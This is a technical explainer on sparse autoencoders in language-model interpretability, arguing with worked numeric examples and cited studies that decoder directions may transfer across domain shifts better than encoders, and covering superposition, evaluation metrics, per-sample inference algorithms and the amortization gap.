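# Why the decoders of sparse autoencoders may transfer across domains better than their encoders

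## The two halves of a sparse autoencoder and what it means for one to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal states of a larger network into parts people can name. Its first half, the encoder, computes which parts are active in a state and how strongly. The second half, the decoder, stores one direction per part and adds up the directions of the active parts to rebuild the state. Researchers use SAEs on language and vision models to detect what a model is representing, such as anger or a string of base64 code, and to steer the model by adding a stored direction to its internal state.

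Training an SAE takes a lot of data, so users may want to reuse one on material unlike its training data. One view is that the decoder's stored directions stay usable on the new material, while the encoder remains specific to the old data. If so, a user can keep the decoder and work out which directions are active by another method. That won't help if the stored directions are wrong, because no encoder can make up for wrong directions.

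### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, every layer of the model holds a vector of numbers x, called an activation. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if features combine by addition. For example, when features 1 and 2 are present with strengths z₁ and z₂, the activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their directions. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that large models work roughly this way. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, break the hypothesis into three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at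 right angles to one another, and only a few features are present in any one activation.

Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped. This overlap causes interference, where, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating".

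For example, a two-dimensional space could have three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). An activation that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, is the vector (1, 0). Testing for feature 2 by taking the inner product with d₂ gives 0.6, even though feature 2 is absent.

Superposition also makes it ambiguous which feature strengths produced a given activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of strengths add up to the same activation. Only the assumption that few features are present at once can single out one list, and only if the directions are spread out enough that no two short lists give the same sum.

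### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE looks for such a short list. Its units are latents, each with a row of the encoder matrix and a column of the decoder matrix, and a latent may or may not correspond to one of the model's own features. The two halves compute

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

Here z is the code, the list of latent strengths, and the latents with non-zero strength form its support. D is the decoder matrix, or dictionary, whose columns are the stored directions. The two b terms are biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ is a thresholding rule that sets most strengths to zero, and three versions are in common use:

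- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that the latent has learned.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. Their loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over the training data. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths in the code, which favors codes with few active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. They fix each column of D at length 1, because an SAE could otherwise shrink the second term by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. The same data shape both halves. The loss rewards columns that reconstruct the training activations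 accurately with a small total strength, and does not directly reward columns that match the model's own features.

Some autoencoders force each encoder row to equal the matching decoder column. Bricken and colleagues did not impose this constraint, and found that the two differed. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64 text and had similar decoder columns, but their encoder rows were less similar, which reduced confusion between them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose replication they published with their paper, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. His explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature while minimizing interference, whereas the decoder has to approximate the feature's true direction regardless of interference.

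The two-dimensional example supports his claim. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 but never feature 3. The encoder rows e₁ = (1, −0.75) and e₂ = (0, 1.25) then work perfectly, each giving 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. Yet neither row points along its feature's direction, and e₂ is about 37 degrees from d₂.

### Four ways for the data to change

A domain shift is any difference between the data researchers train an SAE on and the data they use it on. An encoder transfers if its codes on the new activations stay close to the best sparse codes the dictionary allows, so that the right latents fire at about the right strengths. A decoder transfers if each column still points along the direction the model uses for its feature, and every feature that matters in the new domain has a column. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what has changed.

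The mildest change is in how often features occur. If an SAE is trained on general web text and then used on tax law, many of the same features will appear at different rates. The model is the same, so a decoder column that was accurate before should still be accurate. But the dictionary may lack features that were rare in training. Bricken and colleagues suspect that SAEs have more trouble discovering such features, and found that larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer ones. A feature missed for this reason may be common in the new domain. The encoder has a different problem, because its biases, which determine how large a reading must be before a latent fires, were trained to balance misses against false alarms at the old rates.

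In a compositional shift, the features stay the same but occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example in which the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. Accurate decoder columns need no adjustment, because d₁ and d₃ can be added like any other pair. But an encoder can come to depend on the old pairings, and so can a classifier that takes its codes as input. Either can treat signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, which fails when feature 1 occurs without feature 2. The decoder transfers only if its columns were accurate to begin with, and features that always occur together in training can distort the decoder's columns as well as the encoder's rows.

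Features that were absent from the training data cause problems for both halves. The decoder has no column for such a feature, so it cannot transfer in full, however good its existing columns are. The encoder assigns the new feature to old latents. In the example, row e₂ gives feature 3 a reading of 1, the same as feature 2, whereas a copy of d₂ would have given 0.28. The reading is higher because e₂ is tilted away from d₂ to avoid responding to feature 1, and that tilt makes it respond more strongly to feature 3.

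Finally, the activations themselves may change. If their mean shifts by a vector δ, each latent's pre-activation shifts by the inner product of its encoder row with δ, and latents throughout the dictionary may start or stop firing. The decoder's bias is then wrong, but its columns are still right. If the activations grow longer, their inner products with the encoder rows grow too, while ReLU biases and JumpReLU thresholds stay fixed. A TopK encoder without biases would still select the same latents. Fine-tuning, which means further training of the underlying model, can also rotate the feature directions, in which case the decoder's columns become outdated too.

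In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of movement as the main problem and place it in the decoder. They compute the matrix M, the average of xxᵀ over a domain's activations x, and take its leading eigenvectors as the subspace that the model actively uses there. Their "faithfulness gap" is the distance between this subspace and the leading subspace of the dictionary. They prove that it bounds the avoidable loss when new activations are projected onto the dictionary's subspace. However, the active subspace can rotate even if the dictionary's columns are all still correct. If x = Dz, then M equals D times the average of zzᵀ times Dᵀ, so a change in which features are common, or in which occur together, can rotate the subspace without changing any feature's direction.

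### Measures of success

Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², often reported as a share of the variance in the activations. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. The two are best read together because an SAE can usually lower its error by activating more latents. In a TopK SAE, k caps L0, so L0 is a poor warning sign of a domain shift.

Loss recovered measures how well the larger model still works when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a set of research notes from April 2024, gives an example from the language model GPT-2 XL, using an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60. Inserting the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activation to zero raised it above 10. With 10 as the baseline, the SAE recovers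 (10 − 3.06) / (10 − 2.88), or about 97.5 percent. This percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with a whole layer's state set to zero, which performs very badly. The notes describe the measure as not so useful for deep models.

These numbers can be computed without knowing the true features, but they don't establish that an SAE has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports strong reconstruction from SAEs whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions throughout training. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary, even on data like the SAE's training data.

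Two further measures compare an SAE with the true features, so they need synthetic data, where the experimenter has chosen those features. The cosine between a learned column and a true direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) extends this kind of comparison to a whole SAE. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) matches learned latents one-to-one with true features to maximize the total correlation, then averages the absolute correlations over the matched pairs. The MCC can be computed on codes to evaluate the encoder's output, or on columns to evaluate the dictionary. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, up to the order and scale of the latents.

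### Why one half has to stay fixed

If reconstruction error rises on new data, the encoder may have picked the wrong latents from a good dictionary, or the dictionary may lack the right columns, so that no encoder could do better. The error alone doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, one has to hold either the encoder or the decoder fixed and change the other.

The frozen-decoder test keeps the trained dictionary and discards the encoder. For each activation it solves a fresh optimization problem,

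minimize ½‖x − b_dec − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over z,

which is per-sample inference. No training distribution enters except through D and b_dec. The encoder's shortfall against the best sparse code for the same activation and dictionary is the amortization gap, "amortization" being the practice of training one cheap map in advance instead of solving each case anew. Google DeepMind used the test to judge dictionaries apart from their encoders.

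The running example shows how the test separates error caused by the encoder from error caused by the dictionary. When the input is feature 3 alone, x = (−0.6, 0.8), the encoder activates latent 2 at strength 1. The reconstruction is then d₂, and its squared error is 1.44, which is worse than the error of 1 from an all-zero reconstruction. The best non-negative code for the same two columns puts 0.28 on latent 2 and leaves an error of 0.92. Replacing the encoder therefore removes 0.52 of the error. The remaining 0.92 is due to the dictionary, which has no column for feature 3.

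An accurate per-sample solver minimizes the objective directly, so it should match or beat the encoder on that objective even in the old domain. A gain from using the solver on new data therefore does not by itself show that the encoder failed to transfer. That claim requires the gap between encoder and solver to be wider in the new domain than in the old one, so both must be measured in both domains. Bricken and colleagues also worry that a powerful solver may use the activations to recover features that the model itself cannot access. According to the DeepMind notes, this risk is much smaller when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE.

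The reverse test freezes the encoder and refits the decoder. Lim and colleagues adapt SAEs this way, as does *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) when adapting an SAE to a new domain with few examples. A refitted decoder can compensate for the encoder's errors, so success with this method does not prove that the old decoder columns were wrong. Suppose features 2 and 3 occur equally often and never together. Latent 2 fires at strength 1 for both. With the bias held at zero, the best refitted column is the average of d₂ and d₃, or (0, 0.8). The mean error falls from 0.72 to 0.36, but the column no longer points at either feature.

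### The claim at its strongest

The argument for the decoder is that feature directions belong to the model, which does not change when the text does, so a dictionary learned once on broad data should stay accurate in every domain whose features it covers. The encoder fails when the domain shifts because training fitted each of its rows and thresholds to the interference typical of the training data. Replacing the encoder alone should therefore restore detection, and a decoder column should remain good for steering even where the latent's activations have become unreliable. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) draws a similar contrast, with structure that "resides in the decoder" and encoder weights that are "largely unstructured", but it is about how interpretable the weights are, not how they behave on new data.

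Barin-Pacela and colleagues dispute the claim. In their controlled experiments with known features, the SAEs' decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, and per-sample inference on the same dictionaries brought no meaningful improvement. They tested compositional shift, which introduces no new features and so should have been the easiest kind of shift for the decoder.

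## Why the best encoder depends on the training data

The decoder stores how a model represents each feature in its activations. The encoder has to infer each feature from an activation, and the best way to do that depends on which other features are likely to be present. This asymmetry follows from a short calculation and is the main theoretical reason to expect a decoder to transfer better.

### The best linear readout

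Suppose the activations follow

x = Dz + ε

where the columns of D are the model's true feature directions, z lists the feature strengths, and ε is random noise with variance s² in every dimension, unrelated to z. Feature 1 adds z₁d₁ to the activation whether it occurs in one token in ten or one in a million. A change in frequencies therefore leaves D as it was.

Now take a matrix W and use Wx as an estimate of z. The mean squared error is smallest when W times the average of xxᵀ equals the average of zxᵀ. Writing Σ for the average of zzᵀ, the first average is DΣDᵀ + s²I and the second is ΣDᵀ, so

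W = Σ Dᵀ (D Σ Dᵀ + s²I)⁻¹

The factor Dᵀ takes the inner product of the activation with each column of D. Used alone, it would be a tied encoder, which reads each feature along the same direction the decoder uses to write it.

The inverse corrects those readings for interference. DΣDᵀ + s²I is large along the directions of common or strong features, so its inverse shrinks the readout along those directions. This turns each row of W away from the features most likely to interfere with it. Noise limits how far each row turns, because a row that points away from its own feature must be longer to respond to it at full strength, and a longer row amplifies noise.

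The leading Σ brings in prior information about the features from the training data. Its diagonal entry for a feature is the feature's frequency times its mean squared strength. This entry is small for rare features, which pulls their readings toward zero. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two features occur together, so evidence for one also counts as evidence for the other.

An SAE's encoder is not linear, because it has a threshold, but it is linear plus a constant while the same latents stay active. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) work out that, in this case, each active latent's encoder row should give 1 on its own decoder column and 0 on the columns of the other active latents. Different sets of active latents call for different rows, so a single encoder has to compromise. Training weights each set by how often it occurs, so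 the compromise favors sets that were common in the training data. The next section covers the theorem that no single-pass encoder can be optimal for all sets of active latents.

### One row in two domains

In this example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) as before, but d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), the reverse of the earlier third direction. In training, features 1 and 2 each occur in 10 percent of activations and feature 3 in 0.1 percent, never together, at strength 1 and without noise. The formula gives feature 1 the row (0.99, −0.72), which approaches (1, −0.75) as feature 3 gets rarer. This limit is the row from the earlier example, which cancels feature 2 exactly.

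For other frequencies, as long as the features occur one at a time, the row points along

(1, −0.75t), with t = (q₂ − q₃) / (q₂ + q₃ + s²/0.64)

where q is a feature's frequency times its mean squared strength. If features 2 and 3 trade frequencies, t changes sign and the best row becomes (0.99, 0.72). If they are equally common, t is 0 and the row points along d₁. The best row for feature 1 can therefore swing through more than 70 degrees although none of the three directions has moved, and although feature 1 is as common as before.

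Co-occurrence can instead turn the row toward d₂. If features 1 and 2 always appear together at equal strength, and feature 3 never appears, the best row for feature 1 tends to (0.5, 0.25). This row gives the correct value for feature 1 when features 1 and 2 occur together, but gives 0.5 when either occurs alone.

The trained row (1, −0.75) causes errors in a domain where feature 3 is common. Latent 1 has a reading of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 when feature 3 occurs alone, but only 1.0 when feature 1 does. If the threshold is below 1.0, latent 1 activates for both features. If it is between 1.0 and 1.2, latent 1 activates only for feature 3, and if it is higher, for neither. Adjusting the bias cannot fix this, because feature 3 gives a higher reading than feature 1 whatever the bias is.

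Non-negative sparse inference over the three directions gets the right answer. To reconstruct (0.6, −0.8) exactly, a code must satisfy z₁ + 0.6(z₂ + z₃) = 0.6 and 0.8(z₂ − z₃) = −0.8. The second equation gives z₃ = 1 + z₂, and the first then becomes z₁ + 1.2z₂ = 0. Since z₁ and z₂ can't be negative, both are zero, and (0, 0, 1) is the only exact solution. A sparsity penalty λ lowers the last entry to 1 − λ but doesn't change which entries are nonzero, and neither result depends on the training frequencies.

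The encoder also has a row for feature 3, but with the training frequencies above, the best linear row outputs only 0.02 when the feature is present, because the leading Σ shrinks the row almost to nothing. A trained SAE can avoid much of this shrinkage because a latent with a threshold can stay inactive on most inputs and still respond strongly to a few. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can have a decoder column that points in the right direction while the matching encoder entry almost never ranks among the k largest. A user who compares only decoder columns with the true directions would count that feature as found.

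### What a tied encoder gains and loses

A tied encoder avoids the false alarm on feature 3. Its row for feature 1 is d₁, which gives an output of 0.6 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is present alone at strength 1. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates feature 1 at strength 1 from both, whether feature 2 or feature 3 is the common one in the training data. The table shows the strength each method assigns to latent 1 before any threshold is applied. Sparse inference uses a very small penalty.

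| Features present, each at strength 1 | Trained row (1, −0.75) | Tied row (1, 0) | Sparse inference | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The tied row is steadier than the trained row, but it makes errors too. On the training data, it gives 0.6 whenever feature 2 occurs, while the trained row gives 0. In a domain where features 1 and 2 occur together, the tied row overstates feature 1. It also gives a false positive of 1.2 when features 2 and 3 occur together, because their vertical parts cancel and their horizontal parts add up to (1.2, 0).

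Sparse inference fails on this last case as well. Feature 1 alone at strength 1.2 would also produce the activation (1.2, 0), so the activation is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and sparse inference picks the one with fewer features. This ambiguity comes from having only two dimensions. If the directions were (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, features 2 and 3 together would produce (1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Sparse inference would then return the correct answer, (0, 1, 1), while the tied row would still give 1.2 for feature 1. Tying the encoder protects it from changes in how often features occur, but not from interference that adds up across features.

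### Biases and thresholds

The constants in an encoder also depend on the data. If a linear readout may add a constant, the best one is (I − WD)μ, where μ is the average code and W is now computed from covariances, which measure variation around the mean. With more features than dimensions, WD cannot be the identity matrix, so the rows of W cannot each read one feature and cancel all the others. The best constant therefore depends on μ, which reflects how common and how strong each feature is. The mean activation, Dμ, also shifts with μ. If feature 3 rises from 0.1 to 10 percent of activations, the mean moves by about 0.1 along d₃, and latent 1's average reading rises by about 0.12.

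Costa and Tolooshams derive the bias for a tied encoder whose codes are close to the best ones for the active latents. Latent i's bias should be minus the sum, over the other latents j, of the overlap dᵢᵀdⱼ times the average strength of j when i is active. Suppose features 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.6, and feature 2 accompanies feature 1 half of the time, both at strength 1. The average interference is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the bias should be −0.3. Latent 1 reads 0.7 when feature 1 is alone and 1.3 when feature 2 accompanies it, so its average is correct but each reading is off by 0.3. In a domain where the two features never occur together, every reading of feature 1 is 0.3 too low.

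A threshold depends on frequency in another way. Say a latent's reading is m when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus Gaussian noise of variance τ², which can stand for interference from many other features. If p is the feature's frequency, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is

m/2 + (τ²/m) ln((1 − p)/p)

With m = 1 and τ = 0.3, the best threshold is 0.91 for a feature present in 1 percent of activations and 0.5 for one present in half of them. An encoder that keeps the 0.91 threshold when the feature becomes common misses about 39 percent of its occurrences, compared with about 5 percent at 0.5. Using 0.5 for the rare feature produces about five false alarms for every correct detection. SAE training does not count errors this way, but a similar trade-off shapes its thresholds, because a false firing adds reconstruction error and uses up sparsity, while a miss leaves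 out a needed decoder column. How often these errors occur in practice has to be measured by testing detection in new domains.

### Filters, patterns and causes

Brain researchers described the same asymmetry years before SAEs came into use on language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish patterns, which describe how a brain signal appears across the measurement channels, from filters, which extract the signal from those channels. In their simplest example, channel 1 records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 to remove the disturbance. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in channel 1. Anyone who read the filter as a map of the signal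 would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains it too.

A second example from the same paper shows how much a filter can differ from its pattern. Two experimental conditions differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier weights channel 2 twice as heavily as channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues explain that the pattern itself is the best direction for amplifying the signal, but the filter must also suppress everything else, which requires it to be closer to perpendicular to the strongest disturbances.

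An SAE's decoder columns correspond to patterns and its encoder rows to filters. Steering uses the decoder, as a surgeon deciding where to cut uses the patterns, and detection uses the encoder, as a device that reads a patient's intentions uses the filters. Haufe and colleagues prove that the patterns equal the covariance of the data times the filters times the inverse covariance of the extracted signals. Solving this equation for the filters gives an expression of the same form as the readout formula above. This suggests that one could adapt to a domain shift with little compute by keeping the patterns and recomputing the filters from new data. In the example, with features 1 and 3 now common and feature 2 rare, this would replace the filter (1, −0.75) with roughly (1, 0.75). However, their theorem covers at most as many signals as channels, and an SAE has more latents than dimensions, so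 a recomputed linear encoder would still be a compromise.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove a related result for autoencoders trained on differences between pairs of activations. Their assumptions include enough variety in which features change and no more changing features than dimensions. Under these assumptions, each decoder column recovers one true direction up to scale, and the encoder recovers the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of directions for the features that change within the training pairs. This pseudo-inverse gives the least-squares solution for the features' strengths. In the example, if only feature 1 changes, its encoder row is (1, 0). If feature 2 also changes, the row is (1, −0.75), and if feature 3 changes instead of feature 2, it is (1, 0.75). Adding a feature to the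 data changes the encoder row of every feature that overlaps with it, but leaves the existing decoder columns unchanged.

The reason can also be explained in terms of cause and effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. A model that predicts effects from causes should then still work when the frequencies of the causes change, but a model that infers causes from effects should not. Recognizing a handwritten digit means inferring a cause from its effect, since the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. The paper recommends modeling how causes produce effects, then inverting that model with Bayes' rule, using the current frequencies of the causes.

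In an SAE, the features are the causes and the activation is the effect, so the decoder models the mechanism and the encoder models its inverse. Per-sample inference keeps the decoder but replaces the trained encoder with a separate optimization for each activation. Its objective follows from Bayes' rule if the noise is Gaussian and the feature strengths follow an exponential distribution, with λ setting how strongly large values are penalized. This penalty is the same for every latent, regardless of how often each was active in training. It can still fit a new domain poorly, because some features there may deserve a lower penalty than others.

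Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even when the mechanism itself does not change, a model fitted to finite data may describe it well only for the causes that were common. So an SAE's decoder column for a feature that appeared only a few hundred times in training may be inaccurate, and the error will matter more once the feature becomes frequent. An SAE also has a harder task than the learners in their paper, which train on examples of both cause and effect, because it is trained only on activations and has to infer both the features and the mechanism.

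### Measurements on trained SAEs

Few measurements directly test whether encoder rows in real SAEs point in different directions from decoder columns to cancel co-occurring features. The most direct evidence comes from Costa and Tolooshams, who trained four kinds of SAE, including TopK and JumpReLU versions, on layer 8 of the small language model Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents. They started with a tied encoder without biases, then allowed biases, encoder rows of any length, or fully independent encoder rows.

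When the encoder rows were independent, pairs of latents that were often or strongly active together tended to have decoder columns that overlapped positively, but the encoder row of one gave a reading near zero on the decoder column of the other. This is the relation between (1, −0.75) and d₂, and it appeared across thousands of latents. In these SAEs, the positive and negative overlaps between active latents together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's total energy, so the encoder had a lot of interference to cancel. In the tied SAEs with biases, the learned biases closely matched the formula for average interference, with a typical discrepancy of 0.04 to 0.05 in TopK SAEs and a close variant, and 0.11 to 0.14 in the other two kinds.

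These are patterns across many pairs, and Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that the cancellation is exact for every set of active latents. They also did not test their SAEs on a new domain. They caution that their theory assumes nearly optimal codes, and that this assumption may stop being a good approximation when the data shift.

Their tied baseline complicates the case for tying. These SAEs had no biases and their encoder rows were identical to their decoder columns, so the encoder could not remove interference. Training instead changed the decoder, moving the columns of latents that were often active together toward right angles. This is one of several ways in which training data can distort the decoder. The tied encoder in the table does better because it has the true directions from the start.

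Comparisons between encoder rows and decoder columns are easier to find, but they provide less evidence about the cause. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between a latent's row and column in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The similarities were well below Gemma's in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between (1, −0.75) and d₁ also happens to be 0.8, but rows and columns could differ for other reasons, and the comparison does not show which features, if any, the rows have turned away from.

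A sharper test would train SAEs on two domains and check whether shared features keep their decoder columns while their encoder rows change. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar comparison, which matches the latents of a domain-specific SAE with those of Gemma Scope, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, which is evidence against the idea that changing the training data routinely changes the encoder but not the decoder. This does not refute the calculation, which predicts a change only where a feature's interfering neighbors become more or less common, because the comparison did not single out such features.

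### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that D is correct, which an SAE's training does not guarantee. If the dictionary in the example lacked d₃, sparse inference would represent feature 3 by putting 0.6 on latent 1, a false alarm that no solver could avoid. An inaccurate column causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the column for feature 3 were (0.28, −0.96), about 21 degrees from the true direction, sparse inference would return (0.37, 0, 0.83), activating latent 1 even though feature 1 is absent.

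Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave per-sample inference the true dictionary and trained a classifier on its codes to detect whether one feature exceeded a set strength. On combinations withheld from training, the classifier was about 97 percent accurate with between 50 and 10,000 features. This supports keeping the decoder when it is correct, but the SAEs in their experiments had learned incorrect decoders.

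The calculation also assumes that the model writes a feature along the same direction in both domains. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 2B that may violate this assumption. These latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and seem to track whatever the current text is about. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to judge which of the two latents each continuation resembled more. The judge labelled 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when given examples of the latents' activity from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent when given examples from other passages.

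Those figures come from the pairs that steered best, and Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the latents stand for a general property that is hard to name. If a latent's meaning does change with the passage, its decoder column can stay geometrically accurate in a new domain and still have a different effect there. The independence that Schölkopf and colleagues assume would also fail, because context would influence both which features occur and how the model writes them.

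## The amortization gap: what a single-pass encoder gives up

A single encoder has to compromise between different sets of active features, and the amortization gap is how much worse it performs as a result. Per-sample inference avoids this compromise.

To define it exactly, let x be an activation with the decoder's bias already subtracted. The objective for per-sample inference, known in statistics as the lasso, is then

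J(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with z non-negative. If f is the encoder, its gap on x is

J(f(x)) − min J(z)

and its gap on a domain is the average of this difference over the domain's activations. One encoder can therefore have a small gap on web text and a large one on tax law.

For a TopK SAE, a limit on the number of active latents replaces the penalty. The gap is then the encoder's extra squared error over the best code with at most k active latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) states per-sample inference in this form and notes that solving it exactly is NP-hard, and therefore impractical for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of columns. The paper uses an approximate solver instead. The solver's codes can be worse than the best ones, so its improvement over the encoder may understate the gap.

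An encoder with no amortization gap can still produce an incorrect code, because the code that optimizes the objective may not be the correct one. Mencattini and colleagues point out that the usual objective treats neighboring patches of an image as unrelated, although they tend to share features. On synthetic data, their TopK SAE with an added term for neighboring patches had a higher MCC than the standard version in every comparison, but always reconstructed the activations less well.

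### Solving for one code at a time

Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If feature 1 is present at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 3, the activation is d₁ + 3d₂ and the true code is (1, 3, 0).

A tied encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction, which gives −0.5, 2.5 and −2. ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2.5, 0). The encoder misses feature 1 because feature 2 lowers the first inner product by 1.5.

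The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes the lasso objective. It starts from z = 0 and repeats two operations:

u = z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz)

z = max(0, u − ηλ)

The first step is a gradient step. It computes the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct, x − Dz, and raises the latents whose columns point toward it. The second step is a soft threshold, which lowers every strength by ηλ and sets negative results to zero. The step size η should be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. That eigenvalue is 1.5 here, so η can be 2/3.

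With a negligible penalty, the first round gives (0, 1.67, 0), which still omits feature 1. But once the algorithm subtracts 1.67d₂ from the activation, latent 1's reading rises from −0.5 to 0.33, so the second round activates latent 1 and gives (0.22, 2.22, 0). After ten rounds the code is (0.97, 2.97, 0), and it converges to (1, 3, 0). A larger penalty would leave both strengths too low by 2λ, an effect called shrinkage.

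The first round, starting from zero, computes max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ). This is a ReLU encoder with rows ηd₁, ηd₂ and ηd₃ and all biases equal to −ηλ. An SAE's encoder therefore has the same form as one round of ISTA, with learned weights. Later rounds add the term −ηDᵀDz, which corrects each latent's value for its overlap with the active latents. This correction depends on which latents are active, whereas an encoder row applies the same correction to every activation.

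FISTA is a faster version of ISTA. It uses the same two operations but starts each round from a point a little beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t rounds, the objective is guaranteed to be above its minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/t for ISTA and 1/t² for FISTA.

Pursuit algorithms instead add latents one at a time until they reach a target number. The Google DeepMind notes describe three of them:

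- Matching pursuit picks the column with the largest inner product with the unexplained part of the activation, subtracts that column at the matching strength, and repeats. In the example it picks latent 2 at strength 2.5, then latent 1 at 0.75. The code (0.75, 2.5, 0) has the right latents but the wrong strengths, because the algorithm never revisits a strength.
- Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the strengths of all chosen latents by least squares after each pick. It reaches (1, 3, 0) in two steps.
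- Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with one gradient step of the best length. This needs only matrix multiplications, which suit the processors that run language models. After two steps it also has (0.75, 2.5, 0), and a third step picks latent 2 again and raises it to about 2.9.

The textbook versions allow negative strengths. To match an SAE, which doesn't allow them, the notes adapt gradient pursuit by picking only columns with a positive inner product and setting any negative strength to zero. All three algorithms are greedy, so they can start with the wrong latent if the sum of two features points closer to a third feature's column than to either of their own.

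### A theorem about single-pass encoders

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder consisting of a linear map and a ReLU must have a gap even where per-sample inference can recover every code. Their theorem has these conditions:

- There are N features in M dimensions, with M less than N.
- At most K features are active at once, where K is at least 2, and any combination of up to K features can occur.
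- M is at least K log(N/K), up to a constant.
- The dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. Two different sparse codes then cannot produce nearly the same activation.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that under these conditions a solver can find the true code up to the signs of its entries. The theorem states that no single-pass encoder can do this for every code.

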